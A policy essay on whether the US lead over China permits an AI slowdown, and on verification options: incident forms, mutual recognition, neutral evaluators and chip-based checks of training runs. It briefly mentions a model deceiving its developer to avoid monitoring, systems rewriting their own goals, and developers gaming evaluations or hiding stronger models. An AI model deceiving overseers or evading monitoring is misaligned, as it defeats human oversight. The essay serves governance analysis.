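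### How the American lead limits a slowdown

Interest in what Chinese developers are doing grew after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He wants the most advanced developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. But he also argues, in a passage quoted by Qian, that if American companies slow by more than their lead over China, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

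In government tests in 2026, Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind American ones, depending on the model and the subject. Suppose American developers stopped improving their models for six months while Chinese developers continued at the same speed. The Americans would end up two months ahead if their true lead had been eight months, but two months behind if it had been four.

Slowing down would use up the lead more gradually than stopping:

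time until China catches up = lead ÷ (1 − American speed as a share of Chinese speed)

If American developers worked at half the Chinese speed, a six-month lead would last twelve months and a four-month lead would last eight. This deliberately simple model assumes a constant Chinese pace. Chinese progress might slow too if it depends partly on copying American models, or speed up if Chinese companies obtained more chips.

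The published lags are also the wrong measure for a slowdown, because they compare released models and a slowdown would restrict what companies build internally. The internal gap may be larger than the published one, or smaller if Chinese companies begin withholding their best models. American officials would need information about unreleased models in both countries, updated throughout the slowdown.

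Amodei has since proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help. Such self-improvement would be even harder to observe from abroad, because it takes place inside the company. Users might see its effects only when the company releases its next model.

#### Qian's reply

Qian doubts that better measurements would settle the matter. In Washington, she heard several people say that the United States should extend its lead first and would then be more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how large the lead had to be, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that American policy implicitly treats a larger lead as always better.

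She argues that people treat several other Chinese advantages as signs that the lead is about to disappear. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its developers are short of advanced chips, and a slowdown in America would not turn spare electricity into usable computing power. People also point to stories about scientists returning to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

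If she is right, a government could publish an accurate estimate of the lag every month and officials might still want a larger lag. Measurement would still be useful. One fear she describes is that China has a secret advantage that benchmarks do not capture. Tests of released models cannot rule that out, but inspections of unreleased models and training records could at least make it less likely. Anyone who agreed on an acceptable lead would also have to measure it.

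#### Chinese objections to slowing down

Senior Chinese experts have given little reason to doubt the argument's assumption that China would keep developing AI. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said at a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal. He would restrict only systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, thought evidence and market forces should determine the pace, but he supported mandatory incident reporting.

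The American government has not accepted a slowdown either. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. An agreement to share information is therefore more likely if each side can use it without promising to slow down.

### Proposals for recognition and verification

Amodei told the UN Security Council in September that countries should begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the alert system. Four further steps would give foreign governments different kinds of information, and the later steps would require much more access than the earlier ones.

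#### A common incident form

Gong recommends that the two countries agree on what an AI accident is and which ones they must report. They could build on existing work. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define an incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or lost property. This is very close to the OECD's 2024 definition. The OECD has also produced a common set of fields for incident reports.

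Regulators could still miss important events because of the remaining differences. Under California's law, a model that deceives its developer to avoid monitoring can be reportable before it hurts anyone, but the definition in the Beijing report requires some harmful consequence. Conversely, California counts the theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury, while the Beijing definition might count it as a loss of property.

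An incident form would record what happened, which system was involved and whether the danger had passed. The Chinese government would have to authorise officials or companies to send this information abroad, and the United States would need a federal reporting duty so that it had information to send. The main objection is that if China reported no incidents for a year, American officials could not tell whether none had occurred, developers had missed them or the government had withheld them.

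#### Mutual recognition of disclosures

Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts a document that a company has prepared for another regulator. California's SB 53 contains a small domestic version, which allows the state's emergency office to accept compliance with a suitable federal rule as meeting the law's incident-reporting duty. The European Commission and California could try something similar for safety frameworks, because their requirements overlap.

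Mutual recognition of disclosure rules would save companies work and might persuade a Chinese developer to prepare one set of documents for several markets. A foreign regulator would learn something new only if it also received the documents. China would need to give standing approval under its Data Security Law, so that developers would not have to ask each time. The United States has no comprehensive federal disclosure rule for China to recognise, so it would have to pass one or arrange for state filings to count.

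Chinese filings and European risk assessments cover different risks. China's filing tests mostly concern content, discrimination and users' rights. If the Commission accepted a Chinese filing in place of a European risk assessment, it could end up knowing less about biological weapons or loss of control than it does now. The governments would have to agree on a common minimum before allowing such a substitution.

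In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese news organisation Caixin, Abiri (2026) proposes that the US–China dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Comparing a short list of required tests would be easier than comparing two complete bodies of law.

#### Evaluators that both sides accept

The British and American governments tested Kimi K3 together, but Chinese officials have little reason to regard two allied governments as neutral. An institute in a third country might be more acceptable. Singapore's institute is one candidate, since the country belongs to the network of safety institutes and has close ties with both Washington and Beijing.

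Such an evaluator could use access to models before release to measure dangerous capabilities and safeguards that outsiders cannot test today. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want coordinated evaluations to produce evidence that others can compare, interpret and review. The governments could publish full reports, or limit them to whether a model had passed an agreed threshold.

Beijing would have to let the evaluator use unreleased models, perhaps on the developer's own servers so that no weights left China. Washington would have to accept the same arrangement for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The 2022 audit protocol is one useful precedent, because inspectors could read some sensitive data without routinely taking copies.

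Many officials would object that a good test is sensitive. A test for biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that sees the questions could train its model to pass. Running the test on the developer's servers exposes the questions, while moving the model to the evaluator exposes the weights. Secure hardware under joint control might protect both, but the two governments would have to trust it.

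The evaluator would also see only the model that the company presented, which might not be its strongest.

#### Verification of computing power

Finding undeclared models requires some knowledge of what a company's chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed a way to check large training runs:

1. Chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are training.
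2. The developer keeps a log of each run, including its data, code and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and compare the saved records with the log, repeating small parts of the training to check that it is genuine.

The sample of chips that inspectors check can be small. Suppose a company had 100,000 chips and used 1 percent of them for a secret run. If each of those chips held a usable record, inspectors who checked 300 of the company's chips at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was used in the run. But they would need a reliable register of all the company's chips, because a sample cannot include undeclared chips.

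This would reveal the size of training runs and, if it worked, the existence of large unreleased models. It would answer part of the question behind Amodei's limit, but it would not show whether a model was safe.

Beijing would have to open its data centres and account for domestic as well as imported chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as they tried to develop their own, so a recording feature in American chips would cover a shrinking share of the chips in China. Washington would have to open American data centres in return, including some that also do government work.

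Both governments might refuse because of the access alone, but the method also has a technical weakness. It works best for pre-training, in which chips adjust a model's weights continuously. Qian cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that later training would account for 55 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, up from about 5 percent in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, many chips generate trial answers, which looks much like serving customers. An inspector would have to distinguish the two without reading customers' conversations.
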